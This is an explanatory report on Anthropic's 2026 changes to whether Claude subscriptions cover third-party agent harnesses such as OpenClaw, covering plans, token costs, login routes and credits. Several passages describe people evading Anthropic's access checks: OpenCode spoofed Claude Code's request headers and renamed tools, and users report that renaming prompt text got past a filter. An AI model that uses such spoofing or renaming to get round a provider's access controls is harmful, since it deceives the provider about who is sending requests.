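# Anthropic's April 2026 decision to stop Claude subscriptions covering third-party tools such as OpenClaw

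## Claude subscriptions, OpenClaw and how the two were connected

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a family of large language models. On 3 April 2026, Boris Cherny, head of its programming tool Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would stop covering use through third-party tools at noon Pacific time the next day. These tools are programs from other developers that run on Claude. The best known was OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that subscribers had until then been able to run on an ordinary monthly plan.

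### Monthly plans and the API

Anthropic sells Claude through subscriptions and through its API, an interface that lets software call Claude directly. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee and can use Claude up to a limit. Developers who use the API pay for every token, a unit of text about the length of a short word or part of one. Anthropic charges for both the tokens sent to Claude (instructions, documents and the conversation so far) and the tokens Claude produces, with a higher price for the tokens it produces. Each API call includes a key, a secret code that identifies who pays.

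Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* includes a sample exchange in which someone greets Claude and then asks it to describe language models. The second request uses 30 input tokens, and the answer uses 309 output tokens. The model in the sample is Opus 5.5, which cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in late 2026, according to the *Anthropic* page of OpenClaw's documentation. At those prices, the answer cost about 0.6 cents.

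An individual in April 2026 could choose among three paid plans:

| Plan in April 2026 | Price per month | Use per five-hour session | Name since 30 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro | $20 | baseline | Pro |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 times Pro | Max |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20 times Pro | Ultra |

The session figures for the two Max tiers come from the December 2025 version of Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage*. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* also lists Pro at $17 a month for subscribers who pay for a year upfront. Prices and weekly allowances did not change with the new names, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

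All of these plans cap how much a subscriber may use in a five-hour window and in a week, except that Ultra subscribers with verified accounts have had only the weekly cap since the renaming. Anthropic counts the website, the desktop app and Claude Code against one shared allowance. How fast a subscriber uses it up depends on the model, the length of the conversations and the amount of reasoning requested. The old name "Max 20x" is slightly misleading because the 20 applied to the five-hour window, not the week. Anthropic lists Ultra's weekly allowance as ten times Pro's. The weekly allowance did not change in October, so Max 20x presumably also gave ten times Pro's weekly use just before then.

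API customers pay roughly in proportion to the tokens they send, while subscribers pay a flat fee for usage up to a limit. Anthropic bears the cost when subscribers use more computing within that limit, but it also keeps the full fee from those who barely open the app.

### What a harness does

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or send an email. For that it needs a harness, which is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and calls it repeatedly. Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness, mainly for programming, and comes with every paid plan. OpenClaw is a harness too. The basic loop is the same in both:

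1. The harness sends Claude its instructions, a list of the tools it may use, the conversation so far and the user's new request.
2. Claude returns either a finished answer or a request for a tool, such as "run this command" or "read this file".
3. If Claude has asked for a tool, the harness runs it.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything again, and the loop goes back to step 2.

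Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a programmer tells Claude to fix the failing tests in a file. Claude first asks the harness to run the tests, and three fail. In the second turn, it asks to read the file and the tests. In the third, it edits the file and has the harness run the tests again, and they pass. In the fourth, it reports that the bug is fixed, and the loop stops because that reply contains no tool request. The programmer's single instruction led to four turns, and a bigger job can take dozens of tool calls.

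The harness has to resend everything with each request because the model retains nothing between requests. By the last turn of the example, the request contains the original instructions, the error messages, the contents of both files and the record of the edit. Each request is longer than the one before, and most of it is text that Claude has already processed. Anthropic notes that the API now has a trial feature that stores a conversation for a few minutes, so that the harness need only send what is new.

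Prompt caching avoids much of this repeated work. Anthropic's servers store the text the model has already processed, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model only has to process what comes after it. The match has to start at the beginning of the request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that if something near the top changes, the model must reprocess everything after it.

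### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had founded the document-software company PSPDFKit, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It became CLAWDIS on 3 December and Clawdbot on 2 January 2026. "Clawd" came from an earlier assistant of Steinberger's, which he had named after Claude. Anthropic complained that the name infringed its trademark. Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on 27 January, then to OpenClaw three days later because Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue".

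Anyone can download, run and modify OpenClaw for free. It has no model of its own, so users connect one, such as Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or the Chinese model DeepSeek. The main expense of running OpenClaw is therefore the model.

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or server, and the user talks to it through a messaging app such as Telegram, Signal or Discord. A typical user gives it access to an email account, a calendar and some files, then writes to it much as they would to a human assistant. It can also load "skills", which are folders of written instructions for the model on how to do a particular task and which tools to call.

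OpenClaw also works when nobody has written to it. By default, it prompts the model every 30 minutes, or every hour if the user has connected Claude through a subscription. Its developers call this a heartbeat. The standard prompt tells the model to follow a checklist and to reply with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention, in which case the user sees nothing. The developers' sample checklist has the assistant check for urgent email every 30 minutes and, every two hours, for meetings that need preparation.

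Each heartbeat is a full agent turn that runs the loop described above. At the hourly setting, there are 24 a day, in addition to anything the user asks for. By default, each one also carries the history of the main conversation. The developers put this at around 100,000 tokens per heartbeat, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 if the user has heartbeats start without that history. Users can restrict heartbeats to certain hours or switch them off, and OpenClaw skips one when the checklist is empty or no task on it is due. Even so, this pattern of use differs from that of a person typing into a chat window, because heartbeats can continue while the user is asleep.

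OpenClaw spread very quickly. In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents like OpenClaw post to one another, and its popularity brought attention to OpenClaw too. By 2 March, 247,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and people had made 47,700 copies of the code to modify. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it, so these figures don't show how many people actively used OpenClaw, or how many ran it on a Claude plan. The Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it, and that same month the Chinese government moved to keep it off computers at state agencies and banks for security reasons. Steinberger had announced on 14 February that he was joining Anthropic's rival OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

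### Two routes from a subscription to OpenClaw

The straightforward way to connect OpenClaw to Claude is with an API key, and then Anthropic bills every token. The alternative is the plan login. This is the sign-in (technically OAuth) that lets a program use a person's Claude subscription instead of an API key. Claude Code itself works this way. When a subscriber first starts it, as Anthropic's *Authentication* describes, a browser window opens, the subscriber signs in with the same account as on the Claude website, and Claude Code stores the resulting credential on the computer. For scripts and servers that have no browser, the command `claude setup-token` produces a credential that lasts a year. (The "token" in that name is a kind of password and has nothing to do with tokens of text.)

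Steinberger's project supported subscription logins early on. In January 2026 Clawdbot's *OAuth*, the project's page on logins, listed Claude Pro and Max and OpenAI's Codex as the notable subscriptions it supported. A third-party tool can use a Claude subscription in two different ways, and much of the confusion after April 2026 came from people treating them as the same.

On the direct route, the third-party tool itself calls Claude, using the subscriber's plan login. Suppose a Max 5x subscriber in February 2026 wants OpenClaw to watch an inbox. Following that month's version of OpenClaw's *Anthropic* page, the subscriber runs `claude setup-token`, approves the request in the browser, and pastes the credential into OpenClaw. An hour later, a heartbeat is due, and OpenClaw uses that credential to send Anthropic the instructions, the checklist and the conversation. Claude returns a request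 to read the inbox. OpenClaw fetches the new messages, adds them to the conversation and sends it all back. Anthropic deducts the usage from the subscriber's Max allowance. Claude Code is involved only at the start, when it supplies the credential.

On the Claude Code route, the third-party tool starts Anthropic's Claude Code program, where the subscriber is signed in, and passes work to it. The same subscriber would install Claude Code on the machine where OpenClaw runs, sign in there, and pick Claude Code in OpenClaw's settings as the way to reach Claude. When the heartbeat is due, OpenClaw hands the checklist and its instructions to Claude Code, which calls Claude under its own login and runs the loop. If Claude needs to see the inbox, Claude Code passes the request to a tool that OpenClaw provides. The final answer goes back to OpenClaw, which posts it to the subscriber's Telegram. According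 to *CLI backends*, OpenClaw's documentation on running other companies' command-line programs, OpenClaw never reads or stores Claude Code's login on this route.

The route works this way in late 2026, but it was much more limited shortly before Anthropic's decision. A March 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *CLI Backends* presented it as a text-only "safety net" for times when the normal connection failed. Tools were switched off, so an assistant using this route could not check an inbox. Most of the serious use of OpenClaw on Claude plans before April therefore probably went by the direct route. By mid-April, OpenClaw's *OAuth* page described both routes and advised users to check Anthropic's current policy.

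Anthropic built ways for other programs to use Claude Code. The Claude Agent SDK gives them Claude Code's tools and agent loop, and the command `claude -p` runs Claude Code on a written instruction without a person typing. This does not settle whether a monthly plan should cover such use, because the SDK and the command also work with an API key.

Subscribers would find the two routes hard to tell apart, because the same assistant answers in the same Telegram chat, without an API key, and the use comes out of the same allowance. The difference for Anthropic is who controls the requests. Anthropic's own program assembles and sends them on the Claude Code route, but on the direct route a third-party program determines what goes into each request and in what order, and therefore how much of it prompt caching can reuse.

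The difference in control is smaller than it sounds, though, because OpenClaw still decides when to start Claude Code and supplies a good part of the text. By OpenClaw's own account, a change in its instructions can make Claude Code lose stored text that it would otherwise have reused. OpenClaw can also keep a credential from `claude setup-token` and hand it to Claude Code at the start of a session, which blurs the line between the routes a little, since OpenClaw then holds the login while Claude Code makes the calls. A rule against using plan logins in other companies' programs would stop the direct route but might leave the Claude Code route open, whereas a rule against third-party tools in general could stop both.

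## What Anthropic changed on 4 April 2026

Anthropic had been trying for three months before the April decision to stop outside programs from using its subscriptions, first with technical checks and then with legal demands. But at the start of April, subscribers could still run OpenClaw on a monthly plan.

### Blocked logins from January to March

On about 9 January 2026, some subscribers could no longer connect their usual programs to Claude. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) named OpenCode, an open-source programming tool, and Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called. A timeline by the blogger Gabe Fletcher adds the coding tools Cline and RooCode. Anthropic had given no warning. Users got an error message that their login was "only authorized for use with Claude Code".

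The checks concerned headers, the short lines of information in each request to Anthropic's servers that identify the program sending it. OpenCode sent headers that made its requests look like Claude Code's, so the servers accepted the plan login and counted the usage against the subscription. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* calls this spoofing. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed on X that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". He said that outside harnesses caused bugs Anthropic could not diagnose, and admitted that the new filters had banned some accounts by mistake. Anthropic was reversing those bans.

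OpenCode's developers quickly released a version that accepted ChatGPT subscriptions instead, with OpenAI's cooperation. They also launched their own $200 monthly plan, OpenCode Black. VentureBeat reported that this plan reached Claude through a business API connection. For a while the developers also tried to keep the old login working, for example by renaming OpenCode's tools so that Anthropic's servers would not recognise them.

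Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* reports that in February Anthropic changed its Claude Code documentation to prohibit using plan logins in any other product, but then told users that nothing was changing. The blog timeline *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* reports that on 19 March, after legal demands from Anthropic, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, accepted a code change titled "anthropic legal requests". It removed the program's built-in Anthropic login and the header that imitated Claude Code. The change's page received 540 thumbs down and 18 thumbs up.

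The January checks did not keep OpenClaw out for long. Its documentation still included the direct route in February, and Anthropic treated such use as ongoing in its April email.

There were signs in late March that this would end. On 27 March the model-sharing platform Hugging Face published *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), a guide to moving agents to freely downloadable models. It began by saying that Anthropic was limiting Pro and Max subscribers' use of Claude in open agent platforms, and it named OpenClaw among the agents that might need a new model. Steinberger later said that talks with Anthropic had delayed the change by a week, which would put the original date at about 28 March. Hugging Face may have known of that plan, or may only have been reacting to the OpenCode change eight days before the guide was published.

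### The announcement and its date

Cherny announced the decision on X on Friday 3 April. Jay Peters (2026) reprinted the whole post in *Anthropic essentially bans OpenClaw from Claude by making subscribers pay extra*, a report for The Verge. Cherny wrote that the new rule would start at noon Pacific time the next day. He gave OpenClaw as the example, said that the plans had not been designed for such use and that capacity was limited, and listed ways to keep using these tools for an extra charge.

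Anthropic emailed subscribers the same evening. One recipient, firloop, posted the text on the technology forum Hacker News in *Tell HN*. The email included two points that Cherny's post left out. The policy applied to "all third-party harnesses", and Anthropic would enforce it against OpenClaw first and against more of them "shortly". The Next Web (2026) reported that "shortly" meant in the coming weeks.

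The email set the start at noon Pacific time on 4 April, or 8 pm in Britain. Peters gives the same time, as 3 pm on the US east coast. Some reports wrongly put the start on 5 April, including one in The Decoder (2026), a German outlet, which gave the correct hour. The mistake probably came from the word "tomorrow" in Cherny's post. When The Verge published its report at 11:52 pm UTC on 3 April, it was still Friday afternoon in California but already Saturday in Germany. A German reader who saw the post then would have taken "tomorrow" to mean Sunday, 5 April.

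Going by the same time stamp, subscribers had little notice. The new rule took effect about 19 hours after The Verge published its report, and most of those hours were Friday night and Saturday morning in the United States. Steinberger and Dave Morin, a member of OpenClaw's board, had argued against the change in private. Steinberger said they "tried to talk sense into Anthropic" and that the week's delay was the best they could get.

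### What stopped and what continued

For OpenClaw, the decision was a change in billing, although several headlines called it a ban. In January Anthropic's servers had refused logins from outside programs, whereas from 4 April a subscriber could keep OpenClaw connected with the same plan login and pay for the tokens separately. InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026) quotes another version of the email, according to which such use would "draw from extra usage instead of from your subscription".

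| Way of using Claude | Who paid before | From noon Pacific time on 4 April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude website, desktop and mobile apps | The plan | The plan |
| Claude Code and Claude Cowork | The plan | The plan |
| OpenClaw, direct route with a plan login | The plan | Extra usage |
| Other third-party harnesses with a plan login | The plan, where the login still worked | Extra usage, once Anthropic extended enforcement to them |
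| Any third-party tool with an API key | The user, per token | The user, per token |
| OpenClaw, Claude Code route | The plan | Disputed (see below) |

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. The plan still covered Anthropic's own products, so subscribers could use those to have Claude work unattended. For example, Claude Code's `/loop` command repeats a task on a schedule, and a commenter under firloop's post reported using it regularly on a Max 20x plan.

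For the Max 5x subscriber in the earlier example, whose assistant watches an inbox, each hourly heartbeat used up a little of the Max allowance until noon on 4 April. After that, each one was charged as extra usage. Extra usage normally lets people carry on after they reach a limit, but these charges applied even if the subscriber had barely touched that week's allowance. If the subscriber had not switched extra usage on, the plan login no longer covered OpenClaw at all.

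### The choices left to OpenClaw users

Anyone who wanted to keep using Claude as the model behind OpenClaw could pay per token, through either extra usage or an API key. Extra usage is simpler to set up because it works with the existing login, but Anthropic's *Logging in to your Claude account*, the help page that Cherny's post linked to, describes an API key as the preferred way to connect third-party software. According to the email, subscribers could keep using these tools if they turned on extra usage, but the help page says only that Anthropic "may at its discretion" allow certain tools on those terms.

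With either method, OpenClaw's settings now had a large effect on what users paid. At the late-2026 price of Opus 5.5, a heartbeat of about 100,000 tokens, including the conversation history, costs 40 cents. An assistant that checks in every hour would then cost about $9.60 a day, or nearly $290 a month, even if no one gave it a task. Prompt caching could lower the bill, and starting each heartbeat without the history would cut it to between 20 and 50 cents a day.

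A heavy user's bill could be much higher. In *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester who had been running OpenClaw on a Max plan put the new cost at $25 to $50 a day and called it unacceptable. Over 30 days that is $750 to $1,500, or roughly 4 to 15 times the price of a Max plan, depending on the tier. The analyst admitted to being a demanding user who had the assistant write code, review documents and reorganise files.

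The Next Web wrote of increases of up to 50 times, which would mean a bill of $1,000 a month for a Pro subscriber. Going by the Forrester figures, an OpenClaw user could spend that much, but a Pro subscriber would have had far tighter limits than the analyst and is unlikely to have used so many tokens before the change. An increase of 50 times was therefore probably an extreme case rather than what a typical user faced.

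The remaining choice was to switch to another model. OpenClaw already worked with several, and the Hugging Face guide described two ways to use open models. Users could pay a company to run the model, which Hugging Face recommended as the fastest way to get an agent working again, or run it on their own hardware, with no API charges and more privacy. They could also switch to OpenAI, which had supported the use of its subscriptions in outside tools since January. One Hacker News commenter, replying to a copy of the email, was ready to pay OpenAI the $200 a month instead.

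### The credit, the discounts and the refund

Anthropic offered subscribers three concessions. The first was a one-time credit for extra usage, equal to a month's subscription. Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026) sets the amounts at $20 for Pro, $100 for Max 5x, and $200 for both Max 20x and Team, the plan for organisations.

The credit went to any eligible subscriber, whether or not they had ever used OpenClaw, and they could spend it on Anthropic's own products as well as on third-party ones. In the email Anthropic described it as help with the transition, while on the help page it was there "to celebrate the launch of usage bundles". The conditions were fairly strict:

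- The subscriber had to have joined by 9 am Pacific time on 3 April. Someone who signed up later that day, before hearing of the change, was not eligible.
- The subscriber had to switch on extra usage, which was not possible in the mobile apps, and then claim the credit between 3 and 17 April.
- The credit expired 90 days after the claim, so even the last claimants had to spend it by mid-July.

Extra usage stayed on after the credit ran out. Subscribers who had also turned on automatic top-ups would then pay the standard rate for any usage beyond their plan unless they changed the setting.

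The second concession was a discount for people who paid in advance. Ayyaz Zafar (2026), in *STOP — Claim Your Free Claude Credits Before April 17*, a post from the claim period, listed three bundles:

| Extra usage bought | Price | Discount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | $45 | 10% |
| $250 | $200 | 20% |
| $1,000 | $700 | 30% |

The 30% discount in the email therefore applied only to people who spent $700 at once. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Buy usage bundles* lists the same prices, with a limit of $2,000 worth of discounted usage a month for individual subscribers. Anthropic charged for extra usage at API prices, so a subscriber who bought the largest bundle paid less per token than someone using an API key, even though Anthropic preferred API keys.

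The Forrester analyst needed $25 to $50 worth of tokens a day, so a $200 credit would have lasted four to eight days, and a $100 credit half as long. The largest bundle would then have covered another 20 to 40 days. These offers softened the change for a few weeks but did not restore anything close to the old price. But someone whose OpenClaw did little more than check a calendar might not have used up the credit before it expired.

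The third concession was a full refund. Cherny told subscribers who wanted one to look for a link in an email the next day, Saturday 4 April. The rule took effect that day, so subscribers had to decide whether to leave at about the same time as their subscriptions stopped covering third-party tools.

### The first two weeks

Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) described AI enthusiasts scrambling over that weekend. InfoWorld reported that by Monday 6 April, subscribers were objecting to both the cost and Anthropic's explanation. Much of the practical confusion was about running OpenClaw through Claude Code. The plan still covered Claude Code but not third-party harnesses, and Anthropic's email did not address using the two together.

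The plan may still have applied. In *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, a Hacker News thread about the Team version of the email, one commenter complained that many people wrongly believed Anthropic had banned all third-party harnesses. The commenter linked to a further post by Cherny and said that Anthropic still allowed programs built on the Claude Agent SDK. The SDK runs Claude Code, so a tool built on it works much as OpenClaw does on the Claude Code route. Another commenter asked whether the rule affected code editors such as Zed, which also reach Claude through the SDK.

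However, by 20 April Anthropic's help page prohibited tools that "attempt to route third-party traffic against subscription limits", and Anthropic reserved the right to charge third-party tools to extra usage. Read strictly, the prohibition covers OpenClaw even when Claude Code makes the calls, because the work still originates in OpenClaw. It could also be read more loosely as aimed at programs like the old OpenCode, which pretended to be Claude Code. The same passage also forbids tools to misrepresent their identity, which OpenClaw has no need to do when it starts the real Claude Code.

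Users' reports conflict. Some said that Anthropic had at times recognised OpenClaw from the text of its prompts and blocked it, even when it ran through `claude -p`. Another user replied on 21 April that they had never heard of this and that nobody could reproduce it. This user thought Anthropic only checked an identifier that each application sends with its requests. Both could be right if Anthropic changed its checks during those weeks or applied them only to some accounts. A subscriber who used the Claude Code route in the first half of April could not be sure whether Anthropic would cover a request under the plan, charge it to extra usage, or block it.

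By 21 April, users were also reporting that OpenClaw had said Anthropic allowed the Claude Code route again. The word "again" suggests that OpenClaw's developers, at least, had understood the April rule to cover both routes.

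## How the rule was revised from April to October 2026

Anthropic changed its position on third-party tools several times between April and October 2026. Nearly every change concerned whether the plan would cover OpenClaw when it handed its work to Claude Code, Anthropic's own program. Tools that called Claude directly with a subscriber's plan login were moved to extra usage on 4 April, and no later announcement clearly restored their coverage under the plan.

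### Word from Anthropic staff in April

Around 21 April, users noticed a statement in OpenClaw's documentation, which the Taiwanese technology site kocpc quoted as "Anthropic staff told us OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again". Claude CLI is OpenClaw's name for the Claude Code program. OpenClaw's developers therefore treated the Claude Code route as approved unless Anthropic published a new policy, though they still recommended an API key for an assistant that runs permanently on a server.

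Peter Steinberger wrote in a Hacker News thread about the new wording that OpenClaw's developers had spent time building support for this kind of use after Cherny said on Twitter that it was allowed. They had turned off heartbeats by default on this route to save tokens. But Anthropic, he said, was still blocking parts of OpenClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness sends with its requests. He called the result a "weird limbo where it should work in theory but doesn't in practice". People could get past the filter by renaming a few things, but Steinberger refused to do that.

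This is better evidence of the filtering than anonymous reports, because Steinberger knew what OpenClaw sent and what came back. Steinberger's move to OpenAI is a reason for some caution, but users described much the same thing. In an exchange on 21 April (piazz and throwpoaster, 2026), piazz reported a block based on keywords, which piazz thought Anthropic had since removed, and throwpoaster reported an email threatening a ban unless the user upgraded their billing.

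Another user in the thread ran `claude -p` on temporary virtual machines and got an error message that third-party apps now drew on extra usage. This user did not mention OpenClaw. If no outside tool was involved, Anthropic's filter was also catching people who ran only Anthropic's own command.

It isn't clear when Anthropic gave its permission. One commenter dated OpenClaw's wording to about two weeks earlier, days after the April announcement. Another said the wording had been there since the first day of the block and that nothing had changed, because Anthropic had only ever objected to tools that took the login and called Claude themselves. The second account can't be quite right if, as Steinberger said, Anthropic was also blocking prompts sent through Claude Code.

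By late April, the direct route was still billed as extra usage, while the Claude Code route had Anthropic's permission but didn't work reliably. Anthropic could also easily withdraw that permission, because it rested on posts on X and on what staff had told OpenClaw's developers. Several commenters asked for a proper policy page instead. One pointed to a new Claude Code option, `--bare`, which ignores the plan login and requires an API key or similar credentials. According to documentation the commenter quoted, Anthropic intended to make it the default for `claude -p` in a future release. Scripts that relied on a subscription would then stop working unless their owners changed them.

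### The separate credit announced in May

On 13 May Anthropic announced a different arrangement through ClaudeDevs, its account for developers on X. From 15 June, use of Claude by other software would leave the plan limits and draw on a separate monthly credit. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) listed what the credit would pay for:

- a subscriber's own projects built with the Claude Agent SDK
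- the `claude -p` command
- Claude Code GitHub Actions, which run Claude Code automatically on a project hosted on GitHub
- third-party apps in which people sign in with a Claude subscription through the Agent SDK

Chat, Claude Cowork and interactive Claude Code sessions would continue to count toward the plan limits. The monthly credit would be $20 for Pro, $100 for Max 5x and $200 for Max 20x. Team plans would get $20 for each Standard seat and $100 for each Premium seat, and Enterprise amounts would vary by seat type. Subscribers would have to claim the credit once, after an email that Anthropic planned to send on 8 June.

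Anthropic would deduct usage from the credit at API prices, and unspent credit would expire at the end of the billing cycle. A subscriber who used up the credit could pay for more usage at API prices or wait for the next cycle, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*.

This was a large change for the Claude Code route. OpenClaw could still start Claude Code under a plan login, but its requests would no longer come out of the plan's main allowance. The list did not include the direct route, where a tool sends its own requests without the Agent SDK, so that route presumably stayed on extra usage.

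The credit would cover some requests typed by people, as well as some of Anthropic's own tools. Zed (2026), the company behind the code editor of that name, told its users that the credit would apply to anything running through ACP, a protocol that connects editors to coding agents. Anthropic would therefore count a programmer's requests in Zed as programmatic use even if the programmer typed each one and read every answer, while the same requests typed into Claude Code's own window would count against the plan limits. Anthropic's own `claude -p` and GitHub Actions were also moving to the credit.

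### Restored access or a cut

News reports disagreed about whether this was good news. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* described it as a major reversal of the April policy, with a big catch. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that Anthropic was bringing back support for outside agent tools and putting new limits on paying customers. The Decoder concluded that heavy users of third-party apps would pay more.

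These accounts are compatible because they compare the credit with different earlier arrangements. Under the April rule as most people understood it, a plan covered no OpenClaw use, so a credit of $20 to $200 a month was a gain. But a subscriber using the Claude Code route in early May could draw on the whole plan allowance, which The Decoder called heavily subsidised. For that subscriber, the credit was a cut if their usage at API prices exceeded it.

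The heartbeats described earlier show where the line falls. With the full conversation history, each costs about 40 cents on Opus 5.5 before caching, which serves here as a rough guide. If OpenClaw sent one every hour and did nothing else, the credit would last as follows:

| Plan | Monthly credit | Heartbeats at 40 cents | Days at one an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro | $20 | 50 | 2 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 250 | 10 |
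| Max 20x | $200 | 500 | 21 |

Even the most expensive individual plan would not have covered a month of this. Without the history, a month of hourly heartbeats would cost about $6 to $14, which fits within the Pro credit. A Pro subscriber who ran the assistant this way would have been better off under the May plan, because it would no longer have used up the allowance for chat and Claude Code.

Lydia Hallie, a developer at Anthropic, told subscribers "you don't pay extra". The monthly fee did stay the same and the credit was free, but The Decoder called her statement half the story, because the same amount of automated work would use up a $100 credit much faster than it had used up a Max plan's allowance.

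### The pause on 15 June

The new arrangement never took effect. On 15 June, the day it was due to start, Anthropic announced on its help page *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* that it had paused the changes. For now, subscriptions would continue to cover `claude -p`, the Agent SDK and "third-party app usage".

DevOps.com's *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* described the pause as a relief, though probably a temporary one, for developers who build automated agents on Claude. Anthropic had not said when it would present a revised plan, and its notice gave no reason for the pause. Competition may have played a part, since Axios had reported in May that the billing change gave OpenAI a chance to win over heavy users.

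The pause removed both the cut and the credit. Heavy users of the Claude Code route could still use their full plan allowance, as they wanted. People running a small script or a lightly used assistant lost a credit that would probably have covered all of that use.

The June notice is harder to interpret for the direct route. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), published three weeks later on 6 July, describes signing in to Pi, an open-source coding harness, with a Claude subscription. Pi displayed a warning that Anthropic would charge third-party harness use per token as extra usage, outside the plan limits, and the blogger found that Anthropic did charge this way. This contradicts the notice's words "third-party app usage", which, taken alone, suggest that every outside tool was back on the plan and the April decision no longer applied.

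The post is a long complaint about Anthropic, so its general judgements deserve some caution, but the blogger could easily check the billing. The billing is also closely relevant to OpenClaw, because OpenClaw's agent loop is based on Pi's framework, according to commenters in the April thread.

Anthropic most likely used "third-party app" in June as it had in May, to mean apps built on the Agent SDK, since the notice withdrew the May plan, which had mentioned only apps of that kind. If so, the pause left both routes as they had been in late April, with the Claude Code route covered by the subscription and the direct route on extra usage.

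### API credits from 7 October

On 7 October, Anthropic returned to the idea of a monthly credit, this time without moving any usage out of the plan limits. Max and Team subscribers could claim credits for the API, and their use of the Agent SDK and `claude -p` under a plan login continued to count against the plan.

The amounts resemble those of the May plan, but the two credits work differently:

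| | May plan, never in force | Credits since 7 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pro | $20 | None |
| Max 5x | $100 | $100 |
| Max 20x | $200 | $200 |
| Team | $20 per Standard seat, $100 per Premium seat | The same, up to $500 for the whole team |
| Enterprise | Depended on the seat | None |
| How software signs in | Plan login | API key |
| Agent SDK and `claude -p` under a plan login | Moved off the plan limits | Stay on the plan limits |

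Pro subscribers would have had $20 a month under the May plan but got nothing in October, although their plan still covers the Agent SDK.

A Team plan pools the credits from all its seats. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* gives the example of a team with three Standard seats and two Premium seats. Each Standard seat adds $20 a month and each Premium seat adds $100, so the team shares $260. The cap limits a team to $500 a month, so a team with ten Premium seats gets $50 a seat instead of $100.

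The headline of an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *Claude突然白送500刀* ("Claude suddenly gives away $500", 2026), also came from the cap. The article claims that a team needs at least five Premium seats to get the full amount. This is a small mistake, since 25 Standard seats, or four Premium and five Standard, also add up to $500.

A subscriber claims the credit by linking the plan to an organisation in Claude Console, the website where API customers manage their keys and bills. New subscribers have to wait seven days. They don't need to add a payment card. If the credit runs out and the organisation has no other funds, API requests stop until the next month's credit arrives. Unspent credit expires at the end of each billing cycle.

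OpenClaw users can use the credit only through an API key. 新智元 pointed out that the credit works in any third-party tool that accepts such a key, so a Max subscriber can create one in the linked organisation, paste it into OpenClaw and get the first $100 of each month's use for free. But Anthropic doesn't let the credit pay for extra usage. If the subscriber keeps OpenClaw connected through the plan login instead, the charges go to extra usage and the $100 in the Console account goes unused.

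How long $100 lasts depends mostly on the model. On Opus 5.5, it would last about ten days for the hourly assistant with full history, as in the May calculation. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones, according to OpenClaw. At those prices, a full-history heartbeat costs between 1 and 5 cents, or about $7 to $36 a month, which leaves most of the credit for other work. Users who had chosen Claude for its strongest models might not be happy with Haiku, but it could well be enough for checking an inbox.

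### What a subscription covers in late 2026

Anthropic's pages do not show that the October announcement allowed all third-party apps to use Claude plans. In the October notice on its help page, Anthropic wrote that "nothing changes for your plan" and named only the Agent SDK and `claude -p` as drawing on the plan limits. The sentence about third-party apps comes from the June notice, which is still on the page below the October one.

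Anthropic's legal page for Claude Code is stricter. Plan logins are for ordinary use of Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps. Developers who build products, including those based on the Agent SDK, should use API keys. They may not offer a Claude login in their own apps or route requests through plan credentials on behalf of their users. However, people may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code with their own subscription, even if another company's platform hosts it.

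The help page and the legal page mostly deal with different matters, though they seem to conflict. The help page explains which balance Anthropic charges, and the legal page sets out what developers may build. For example, if a subscriber writes a script that uses the Agent SDK to sort their own files, the plan covers it and nothing on the legal page forbids it. If a company put the same script into an app and had its customers sign in to the app with their Claude plans, it would break the developer rules, even if Anthropic's billing system kept deducting the usage from those plans.

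OpenClaw's Claude Code route appears to fall under the exception. The user signs in to Claude Code through Anthropic's own process, and OpenClaw doesn't read the login. In November, OpenClaw's developers still understood the plan to cover this route, and they warned users that Anthropic could change that coverage without any update to OpenClaw.

This reading has two weak points, though. Anthropic bases its advertised limits on "ordinary, individual usage" of Claude Code and the Agent SDK, and it doesn't say whether running an assistant through the night counts as ordinary. It also forbids developers to collect, store or pass on login credentials, while OpenClaw has an option to save a credential from `claude setup-token` and give it to Claude Code. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, so its developers never receive that credential, but under a strict reading Anthropic could still treat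 the option as a violation. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these rules without notice.

It is less certain that subscriptions cover the direct route. In November, OpenClaw's documentation still explained how to paste in a setup token and send requests straight to Claude. OpenClaw shows these users both their plan limits and their extra-usage budget, so its display doesn't establish which of the two Anthropic charges. The July blog post is the latest clear report on this, and Anthropic has announced no change since.

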